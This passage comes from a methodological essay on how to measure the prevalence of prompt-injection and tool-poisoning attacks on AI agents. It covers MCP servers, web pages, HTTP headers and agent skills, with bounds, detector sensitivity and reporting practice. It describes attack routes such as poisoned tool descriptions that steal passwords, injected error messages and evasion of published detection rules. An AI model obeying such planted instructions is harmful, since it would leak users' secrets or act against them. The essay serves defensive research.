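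Differences in population and date probably explain less. Hasan and colleagues studied servers with at least ten stars, while the median server in the census had one, but there is no obvious reason why poisoning would be more common among popular servers. They also compiled their list of servers in March 2025, a month before Invariant Labs published its warning about tool poisoning. Attackers could have used the method before then, but it would be odd if one in 18 popular servers already contained it and almost none did a year later.

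The source of the descriptions could matter more. Because mcp-scan gets them from a running server, it can read text that the server assembles only at startup, which Kraishan's scanner could not. Reading the four flagged descriptions would show whether this difference explains any of the gap.

### What no zero can exclude

**Attacks outside the definition.** Even a perfect scan of tool descriptions would miss attacks that a server delivers in other ways. Li and Gao built tools that failed on purpose and returned an error message containing a request for extra information, such as the contents of a private file. They tested these on ten combinations of AI application and model. Averaged over all their tests, the error messages worked in 88% of trials and poisoned descriptions in 75%, although Li and Gao ran each test only five times.

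**Content shown only to chosen agents.** About 36% of the version records in the MCP registry give the address of a server that runs on someone else's machine. The server's operator can publish clean code on GitHub and run different code, or send a poisoned description only to one company's customers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tests running servers on the internet instead of their code, which can reveal a mismatch with the published version but not a description that the server doesn't send to the researchers.

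**Attacks outside the sampling frame.** A worm called Sandworm_Mode spread in February 2026 through packages on npm, a registry of JavaScript software. According to CyberInsider, it added a rogue MCP server to the settings of AI applications on infected computers. In this real case of tool poisoning, the server's tools had harmless names such as "scan_dependencies" but contained hidden instructions to collect passwords and keys without telling the user. The worm installed the server directly, so victims did not have to find it in an MCP registry, and a survey of those registries could miss it. SecurityWeek reports that the malicious npm packages have since been removed, so a later survey of npm would not find them either.

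NorthEcho wrote in March 2026 that no one was exploiting tool poisoning. The scan of 1,139 servers could not support such a general claim, and the worm had already disproved it.

**Narrowly targeted attacks.** A bound of 0.071% still allows about 15 poisoned servers in a registry of 21,643. A prevalence survey gives every server equal weight, but an attacker who wants to rob one bank needs only one poisoned server, perhaps with a name similar to that of a tool the bank already uses. Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages on npm whose names differed only in an added word such as "server", and in 81% of these groups the packages came from different developers. Most of these packages are presumably legitimate, which makes a malicious one easier to hide.

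A zero result can't rule out attacks that began after the August 2026 snapshot. The official registry grew from nothing to 21,643 servers in eleven months, or almost 2,000 a month. If it continues at that pace, about a third of its servers will be newer than the snapshot six months after it was taken.

### Why an old zero expires quickly

Disease surveys also go out of date, but usually more slowly, because an infection in cattle has to spread from one animal or herd to the next. An attacker could use a script to upload about 220 poisoned servers to the MCP registry in a day, enough to raise the prevalence from zero to 1%, if the registry didn't stop it. Kraishan found one server with 1,159 published versions.

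Attackers can also take over servers that were clean on the day of the survey. GitHub lets other people register the name of a deleted account after 90 days. Li and Gao found 212 registry entries that pointed to deleted accounts whose names were available, and another 304 that pointed to the old names of renamed accounts. Anyone who claimed such a name could put a poisoned server behind an existing entry without changing the number of entries or the listing users see.

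The contents change quickly even without a takeover. Among the 8,900 servers in the census with more than one version, 41% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host. At least half of the servers that changed anything did so on the day they were first published. Kraishan doesn't claim that the 370 moves were malicious, and most were probably routine. But the registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so a change from a clean tool description to a poisoned one wouldn't appear there.

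Finally, publishing a survey's detection rules can lower their sensitivity. Kraishan and NorthEcho both published their rules, which lets other researchers check and repeat their work but also lets an attacker test a description and reword it until no rule matches. A repeat survey with the same rules could therefore find zero again even if attacks had become more common.

A negative result stays valid longer for a fixed copy of the software. If a company scans one version of a server, runs that version on its own computers and blocks updates, later changes in the registry don't affect it. The remaining doubt is whether the scan missed something.

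### From a bound to expected encounters

A very low bound can still allow many attacks if agents read enough pages. Suppose a survey finds no attack in 300,000 random web pages, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000. A company runs AI agents that read a million random pages a day. At the bound, they would meet

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 affected pages a day

or about 3,650 a year.

At the upper bound of about 3/n, agents that read m pages would encounter an expected 3 × m/n affected pages. To bring this number below one a day for these agents, researchers would have to examine more than three million random pages and find nothing. Based on the original 300,000 pages, a person whose assistant reads 20 pages a day would encounter, on average, at most one affected page in about 14 years.

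If models obeyed 1.6% of the injections, as in the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, 10 encounters a day would lead to about one hijacked agent every six days. But real agents don't choose pages at random. There would be one encounter a day if affected pages received a tenth of the average page's visits, and 100 if they received ten times the average.

For tool servers, the number of installations matters more than the number of visits, because the application sends the descriptions of all installed tools to the model with each request. A single poisoned server can therefore affect every task. Suppose a company's developers install 200 servers chosen at random from the registry. The table applies the Wilson bounds from the census to this example.

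| Assumption | Upper bound | Poisoned servers expected among 200 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published bound | 0.027% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Readable descriptions only | 0.091% | 0.18 | 17% |
| Readable descriptions only, 10% sensitivity | 0.91% | 1.8 | 84% |

These are worst cases at each bound, not forecasts. But a company that relied on the published figure could reasonably decide it didn't need to check 200 servers, while the figure in the last row would justify checking all of them.

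### What a zero can refute

A zero is most useful for rebutting a specific claim that an attack is common. Suppose a security company tells the consumer group that 1% of online-shop pages carry instructions aimed at AI agents. The group's 3,000 random pages should then contain about 30 such pages. A detector with 50% sensitivity would find none only about 3 times in 10 million. Even without knowing the exact sensitivity, the group can reject the claim at 95% confidence as long as its detector catches at least 10% of cases.

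In general, a zero in n random units refutes a claimed prevalence p if sensitivity is at least

3/(n × p)

For the 4,238 repositories with readable descriptions, the requirements are as follows.

| Claimed prevalence | Sensitivity needed to refute it |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 71% |
| 0.05% | Impossible with this sample |

The scanner surely catches more than 7% of overt poisoning, so the census is strong evidence against the claim that 1% of readable servers contain it. The census is also strong evidence against a rate of 5.5%, unless almost all the poisoned descriptions are disguised. For 1% of the whole registry to be poisoned, the servers with unread descriptions would need a rate of about 1.25%, some 18 times the upper bound for the others. That is possible, since attackers may avoid publishing code, but anyone who claims it would need to give evidence.

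A zero result can also help set priorities. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that 6.8% of scanned servers accept network connections without authentication, about 75 times the Wilson bound for overt poisoning in readable descriptions. He concludes that safer default settings would do more for the registry's security than work on exotic attacks. However, an attacker may never exploit missing authentication, while a poisoned description is an attack already in place. The comparison supports fixing the defaults first, but not NorthEcho's broader conclusion that the security community has prepared for "the wrong fight".

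Researchers can also use a zero as a baseline. If a second random sample of the same size contains five cases, prevalence has probably risen. If it had not changed, each case would have been equally likely to appear in either sample, and the chance of all five appearing in the second would be 1 in 32. With four cases the chance is 1 in 16, which is above the usual 5% significance threshold. The comparison requires the same definition of an attack and a detector that catches current attacks as well as it caught earlier ones, so researchers should keep the original files and run any improved detector on both samples.

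## Judging published surveys and reporting a new one

The checks that changed how to interpret Kraishan's zero result also apply to surveys that find attacks. A reader can ask how the researchers defined a case, how many units they examined, how they chose them, whether they measured their detector's errors, and how much chance could have affected the result.

Five reports from 2026 fare very differently under these questions. Google compared prompt injections in several editions of Common Crawl. In *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attacks it detected on websites. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) presents a search of response headers by the security company Signals Corps. The other two concern agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task.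 In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for malicious skills in two public registries. ClawSecure (2026), which makes a skill scanner, announced the results of its own audit.

| | Definition | Denominator | Selection | Detector's errors | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Six purposes, two of them malicious | Editions of 2–3 billion pages | Public web archive | People reviewed flags; misses unmeasured | Impossible without counts |
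| Unit 42 | Four levels of severity, by intent | No defined set of pages | Company telemetry | No rate to correct | Impossible |
| Andrews | Header text that tries to give an AI orders | 217 million responses, but the cases are sites | A tenth of one crawl | Counted harmless keyword matches | Requires the number of sites |
| Liu and colleagues | Malicious behaviour seen in a test run | 98,380 skills | All skills found in two registries | Tested precision and rechecked rejected candidates | No sampling error for the two registries |
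| ClawSecure | "Indicators" of one malware campaign | About 2,890 skills | Lists of popular skills | Automated findings | Not justified for a non-random sample |

### Is a 32% rise more than chance?

Google searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI", used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, and had people check the results. It reports a 32% rise in its malicious category from November 2025 to February 2026, but gives no counts and doesn't say whether the number of cases rose or their share of the pages. The archive's monthly editions vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, so the number of cases could rise by a third just because the second edition was larger.

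Suppose that both scans covered the same number of pages and found x₁ and x₂ cases. If nothing had changed, each case would have been equally likely to turn up in either scan, and a standard test for two Poisson counts (counts of rare, independent events) uses

z = (x₂ − x₁)/√(x₁ + x₂)

A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Every pair of counts in this table would appear in a report as a 32% rise.

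| First scan | Second scan | z | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 | 1.05 | −21% to +122% |
| 88 | 116 | 1.96 | 0% to +74% |
| 180 | 238 | 2.84 | +9% to +60% |
| 1,000 | 1,320 | 6.64 | +22% to +43% |

A 32% rise is therefore statistically significant only if the first scan finds at least about 88 cases and the second about 116. The exact binomial version of the test is slightly stricter and requires about 93 and 123. Researchers planning such a comparison need more cases, because with 88 expected in the first scan, a true rise of 32% would produce a significant result only about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, they need roughly 180 expected cases in the first scan.

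Google's counts may have been lower than that. Google describes its data-theft cases as "a small number", and the two closest categories in Khodayari and colleagues' data total at most 170 injections across three sources.

If the scans differ in size but prevalence is unchanged, each case has a chance of n₂/(n₁ + n₂) of falling in the second scan, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pages scanned. Suppose the first scan covered 2.2 billion pages and the second 2.6 billion. We would then expect about 110 of 204 cases in the second scan, and finding 116 there would be unremarkable (z of about 0.8).

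The test also assumes that cases are independent. If attackers always put the same text on ten pages at once, 88 pages represent only about nine decisions, and the comparison needs counts of about 880 and 1,160 pages. Counting hosts or distinct texts instead of pages reduces this problem.

Pages that appear in both scans are not independent either, but the overlap can make a change easier to detect. Suppose researchers follow a fixed list of pages and find 50 affected in November and 66 in February, with 40 affected both times. Ten pages have then lost their injection and 26 have gained one. Comparing 26 with 10 gives a z of 2.7, whereas treating 66 and 50 as separate counts gives 1.5. This works only if the researchers check every page on the list both times. Otherwise, a page that the crawler skipped would look like one whose owner had removed the injection.

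The detector also has to stay the same. If a newer model raised sensitivity from 60% to 79%, the count would rise by about 32% with no new attacks. Even if the same version scans both archives, reviewers who have learned what to look for may find more in the second. The researchers also have to choose the two dates in advance. Google repeated its scan on multiple editions and reports one comparison. A team that examined four monthly editions and published whichever pair differed most would find a "significant" change about 20% of the time even if nothing had changed.

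Readers can't tell from Google's 32% increase whether interest in these attacks is growing unless they also have the two counts, the number of pages scanned for each, and a statement that the detector stayed the same. Google may well be right that interest is growing.

### Detections without a denominator

Unit 42 reports a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Some used invisible text, and others used encoded instructions or commands in several languages. Unit 42 calls this the first reported real-world prompt injection designed to get past an AI advertisement reviewer, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer. Other pages contained instructions meant to make AI agents delete a database or buy a subscription.

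A single confirmed case refutes the claim that nobody attempts this attack. Unit 42 also identified 22 techniques in use, and other researchers can plant examples of these to test a detector. Some pages use a script to assemble the attacker's instruction after loading, so a survey of archived source code could miss it even with a very long list of phrases.

Without a denominator, none of this shows how common the attacks are. Unit 42's conclusion that attackers are "actively" using the method is reasonable if it means that some attackers are, but not if it means that many are.

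A method's share of detected attacks can differ from its share of all attacks, because a detector may catch some methods more often than others. According to Andrews, social engineering made up 85.2% of the jailbreak methods in Unit 42's data, which covers the attacks Unit 42 detected. If its detector caught 90% of attacks that used social engineering and 30% of all others, the true share would be about 66%.

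*Fooling AI Agents* is itself a good test for a case definition. The page quotes several attacks and begins with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the quoted commands, but nobody would want to count it as an attack.

The security company Forcepoint also searched for injections, using phrases such as "If you are an LLM". Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes two of Forcepoint's finds: a complete set of instructions for making a PayPal payment, and a template that appeared on several domains. Both are useful evidence of what attackers try, but adding them to Unit 42's cases still doesn't give a prevalence.

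Hidden prompts in academic manuscripts raise the same difficulty. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported preprints (papers posted before peer review) with concealed instructions to AI reviewers, such as an order to write only positive reviews. Zhicheng Lin later identified 18 affected manuscripts, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. That is 0.09% if the search covered 20,000 manuscripts, but 0.0009% if it covered two million. A survey could search the source files of a random sample from a preprint server, but it should sample versions instead of papers. One manuscript's affected version was withdrawn and replaced, and a survey that downloads only the latest versions would miss such cases.

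Search Engine Journal mentions a study from May 2026 that found hidden injections in roughly 1% of 196,682 résumés, or about 2,000. If the résumés were a random sample, the 95% interval would be 0.96% to 1.04%. Sampling error is small in a sample this large, so the figure depends almost entirely on where the résumés came from and what counted as a hidden injection. For example, an applicant who adds invisible keywords to a résumé hides text from human readers without giving a model any instruction.

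### Thirty sites, 217 million responses

Signals Corps read the headers of 217,097,223 page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl, and found 30 sites that sent injection attempts. The ratio of these numbers, about one in 7 million, is not a prevalence because it divides sites by responses.

The number of sites in that tenth depends on how Signals Corps selected it. If "site" means host and the crawl covered about 47 million hosts, as the October 2025 crawl did, selecting a tenth of the hosts would give about 4.7 million. Selecting a tenth of the individual pages would include many more hosts, up to nearly all 47 million. The rate would therefore be between 0.6 and 6.4 affected sites per million.

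If the tenth consisted of random pages, large sites were also more likely to be included. A site with m pages in the full crawl has a chance of

1 − 0.9^m

of supplying at least one response. This is 10% for a site with one page, 41% for five pages and over 99% for 48. To estimate the number of affected sites in the full crawl, a researcher would weight each of the 30 by the inverse of its chance, so an affected site with a single page would count ten times. This assumes that a site sends the header with every page, as site-wide settings usually make it do.

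The definition of an attack affects a survey's result even more than the denominator does. Signals Corps found 7,959 sites with a header written for AI systems, but only 30 with injection attempts. Most of the headers only point to another resource, such as a file of guidance for AI systems. Of the 30 injection attempts, 22 were pranks, so a survey limited to serious attacks could count at most eight. ilsoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* explains that one header the company found came from AgentPwn, a research project that sets traps for AI agents. The header contained an instruction for agents to run a command that downloads a genuine security tool.

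These results don't contradict trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), which reports that 7,887 of Khodayari and colleagues' 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers. That figure counts injections and includes those from Censys and Shodan.

Signals Corps did measure one source of false alarms. Another 1,709 sites had headers that matched its AI keywords but were not addressed to AI systems, and a detector that checked only header names would have wrongly flagged 910 of them. It also found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified its visitor as an AI bot. At 136 of these, the server had classified Common Crawl's crawler as an AI bot, so the archive may contain what those sites show to AI bots, although a server can still treat one company's agent differently from another's.

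A companion scan listed alongside Andrews' article uses the same unit, the site, in its numerator and denominator. Signals Corps read the llms.txt files, which give AI systems guidance about a site, of 113,457 sites in Common Crawl and found injection attempts in two. That is about 18 per million, with an exact 95% interval of 2 to 64 per million if the sites are treated as an independent random sample. This rate describes only archived sites with an llms.txt file. Their owners have chosen to address AI systems, so the rate may be quite different for other sites.

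### From 0.16% to 18.7% of agent skills

Surveys of malicious skills have usable denominators, but their results differ by a factor of more than 100.

| | Skills examined | Reported as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, two registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills*, seven registries | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Koi Security, the ClawHub marketplace | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
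| ClawSecure, popular skills | about 2,890 | 539 | 18.7% |

Liu and colleagues describe their procedure in the most detail. In January 2026, they collected skills from two sites that index public GitHub repositories, then used text patterns and an AI model to pick out 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and watched for attempts to send the passwords elsewhere or other suspicious behavior. Two reviewers then examined the 762 skills that showed at least one warning sign and confirmed 157 as malicious.

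Other researchers have reported much larger percentages because they stopped at an earlier stage. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky and a Cisco scanner that rated 10.7% as critical. Their own patterns flagged 4.4%. A program that reads passwords may be stealing them or may be a password manager, and it is hard to tell which from a text pattern.

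The survey's 0.16% prevalence is more likely to be too low than too high. Two researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9%, or about eight, were missed attacks. If the 413 were a random tenth, the procedure missed about 80 attacks in all, which would bring the total to 237 and the prevalence to 0.24%. The exact interval for 8 in 413 runs from about 35 to 156 missed attacks, so the sandbox test and review caught between half and four fifths of the malicious candidates.

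Another 93.2% of the 4,130 flagged skills contained code that did not activate during the 60-second test. Liu and colleagues call these dormant triggers and did not class them as missed attacks. If one in ten was malicious, there would be a further 385 cases. Another 94,093 skills matched no pattern, and if one in a thousand of those was malicious, that would add 94 more. Reviewers can reduce the uncertainty about dormant triggers by running more of the code for longer, and the uncertainty about unmatched skills by reading a random sample of them.

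Some of the checks offer less support than they seem to. The stated precision of 99.6% comes from a test set of 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills, so it can't be applied to a registry where malicious skills are rare. The reviewers reportedly agreed on 94.5% of their judgments, which would leave about 42 disagreements on 762 skills, but the paper describes only nine. Liu and colleagues also treat the removal of all 157 skills as independent confirmation, but a registry might remove any skill that security researchers call malicious, and the paper itself says that neither registry vets its listings.

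One publisher was responsible for 54.1% of the confirmed cases, or about 85 skills. Without that publisher, prevalence falls to 0.07%. Koi Security's much higher figure depends even more on a single source. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that 335 of the 341 skills belong to one campaign, ClawHavoc, which tricked users into installing a password-stealing program. The other six make up 0.21% of the skills examined, close to the rates in the two largest surveys.

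Users could install the campaign's skills, so a prevalence figure for ClawHub should include them. But a survey should report the number of publishers or campaigns beside the number of skills, because 341 cases from a few attackers don't reliably indicate how many will appear next month. These cases also make a poor test set for detectors. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A detector that recognised only this trick could find 86% of the known cases and none of the others. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) breaks down its detector's recall on 131 confirmed malicious skills by type of threat instead of relying on a single average.

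*MalSkills* (2026) covers more registries than Liu and colleagues do. Its detector flagged 620 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, a precision of 65%. The reported prevalence of 0.27% therefore excludes known false alarms, but the review does not show how many of the 149,488 unflagged skills are malicious.

ClawSecure's 18.7% is the weakest of the four figures as an estimate of prevalence. The company took the skills it surveyed from a curated list and a repository, and describes them as the most popular. In its promotional material, it claims that one in five OpenClaw skills are sending data to attackers, but the 18.7% only counts automated matches within that selected group. To support the claim, the company would need to sample randomly from all skills and test what the flagged ones do.

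Survey dates may also explain some of the differences. In February 2026, ClawHub began scanning every published skill, blocking malicious ones from download and rescanning active ones daily, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). A survey of downloadable skills after that date counts only the malicious skills that scanning missed. Comparing its result with Koi Security's earlier figure could show how well the scanning works, but not whether attackers had lost interest. A copied list or repository may still contain skills that ClawHub has blocked.

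A much smaller scan shows how useful planted cases can be. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) examined 107 skills, plugins and groups of settings for the company Workloft. They read all 276 serious warnings the scanner raised and found nothing malicious. The scanner blocked 9 of 10 malicious skills they had planted. The lower 95% bound on its sensitivity is therefore about 61%, so if one of the 107 items were malicious, the scan could have had up to a 39% chance of missing it. This result helps Workloft, which wants to know about those 107 items. It is no evidence about skills in general, since even a random sample of 107 would probably contain no malicious skill at the rate Liu and colleagues found.

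### Registering the plan

A written plan prevents researchers from adjusting their definition to fit the result, but readers have to trust them about when they wrote it. Researchers can solve this by preregistering the plan, which means depositing a dated copy with a public registry before anyone examines the data. Besides the definition, unit and exclusions, the plan should cover the maximum sample size, the method for calculating the interval and any comparison with an earlier survey.

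Publishing the detector's rules that early would help attackers avoid them. The consumer group can ask the registry to keep the plan private until the results appear, or it can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anybody edits the text. When the group releases the plan, readers can recalculate the code to confirm that the file is the original.

A group that has preregistered its survey can still amend its definition of an attack and reclassify its pages when a new kind of attack turns up. The report then gives the counts under both the original and amended definitions, with the date and reason for the change.

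### Notifying owners and releasing data

The group should save a copy of each affected page, finish collecting its sample and then notify the people who can remove the text. Notifying them during collection would lower the prevalence the group is trying to measure. But if an attack is stealing passwords, the group should report it immediately and count it as it was when found.

Whom to notify depends on who placed the text. The operator of a forum or a hacked shop may not know the text is there and can remove it. If the operator wrote it, notifying them only warns the attacker, so the group should instead contact the hosting company or the makers of the targeted AI agents. For a malicious skill, the registry is the obvious contact. The published report should state how many owners the group contacted, how many replied and how many attacks were still online on a stated date.

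Other researchers need data to check the result, but a list of working attacks can help people copy them. Liu and colleagues reported their 157 confirmed malicious skills, then published them with their detection program. They withheld the list of 4,287 candidates because distributing it could spread malware. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) documents many of its 76 confirmed malicious skills but leaves some out because they were still active or contained sensitive information.

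Replacing web addresses with hashes offers little protection, because anyone can hash every address in a public archive and look for matches. Random identifiers are safer. The group can publish its sampling program, the random seed and the list of all 3,000 pages in the sample, without marking which ones are affected. It can also publish the overall counts and shortened examples of each attack, and give the complete data to researchers who agree to conditions. If the survey finds no attacks, the group has no affected pages to conceal and can release the whole sample, subject to privacy and copyright.

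The examples need careful formatting because AI agents will also read the report. Unit 42 shows many of the injections as images and breaks up web addresses so that nobody can open them by accident. Agents are less likely to mistake an image for an instruction, but images are harder to search, so it is worth giving researchers a separate, searchable file.

### What to report

| Item | What the report should state |
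|---|---|
| Population and frame | What the claim covers, which list supplied the units and what that list leaves out |
| Date | When the researchers collected the content, not only when they published |
| Definition | The rule for a case, with examples of accepted and rejected text |
| Unit | What one case is, and the same unit in the denominator |
| Selection | Random, complete or search-ranked; weights and clusters, if any |
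| Losses | How many units failed to load, were too large or made the detector refuse |
| Detector | Rules, software and model versions, and what the reviewers did |
| Errors | Numbers behind sensitivity and precision, and where the test cases came from |
| Counts | Units examined, flagged and confirmed, plus the number of hosts or publishers |
| Uncertainty | Confidence level, method, and whether the interval is one-sided |
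| Change over time | Both counts, both denominators and any difference in the procedure |
| Plan and follow-up | Registered plan, departures from it, notifications and access to the data |

For the consumer group, suppose that 2,850 of its 3,000 random pages load. Its whole procedure, including human review, has found 57 of 60 planted injections. The lower 97.5% bound on sensitivity is then 86.1%. If the survey finds nothing, the corresponding bound on the share of confirmed cases is 1 − 0.025^(1/2,850), or 0.129%. Dividing this by 86.1% gives an overall 95% bound of 0.15%. The group could write:

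> The consumer group drew 3,000 pages at random from an archive of 400,000 online-shop pages and downloaded them on 1 June 2026. It examined the 2,850 pages that loaded in full and found none with instructions that would harm a shopper if an AI agent obeyed them. The same procedure detected 57 of 60 planted examples (95%), which were written by a person who had not seen the search rules. If it detects real attacks equally well, at most about 0.15% of the archive's loadable pages carried such instructions, at 95% confidence. The limit is an exact one-sided binomial bound that allows for uncertainty in the measured detection rate. It does not cover shops missing from the archive, pages that failed to load or text shown only to selected AI agents.

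If two pages are affected, the same method gives a bound of 0.253% on the share of confirmed cases, or 0.29% after allowing for missed attacks:

> The consumer group drew 3,000 pages at random from an archive of 400,000 online-shop pages and downloaded them on 1 June 2026. Of the 2,850 pages that loaded in full, two pages from different shops contained instructions that would harm a shopper if an AI agent obeyed them. Two reviewers confirmed both. The procedure detected 57 of 60 planted examples (95%). Corrected for missed attacks, the estimated prevalence is 0.07% of loadable pages, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.29%. The bound uses the exact binomial method and allows for uncertainty in the detection rate. The estimate is based on two cases and does not cover shops missing from the archive, pages that failed to load or text shown only to selected AI agents.

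A newspaper will probably shorten either statement to one line, so the group should write that line itself. An accurate line for the first survey is "No harmful AI instructions found on 2,850 shop pages". "Online shops free of AI attacks" would be wrong because the bound allows for up to about 600 affected pages in the archive.
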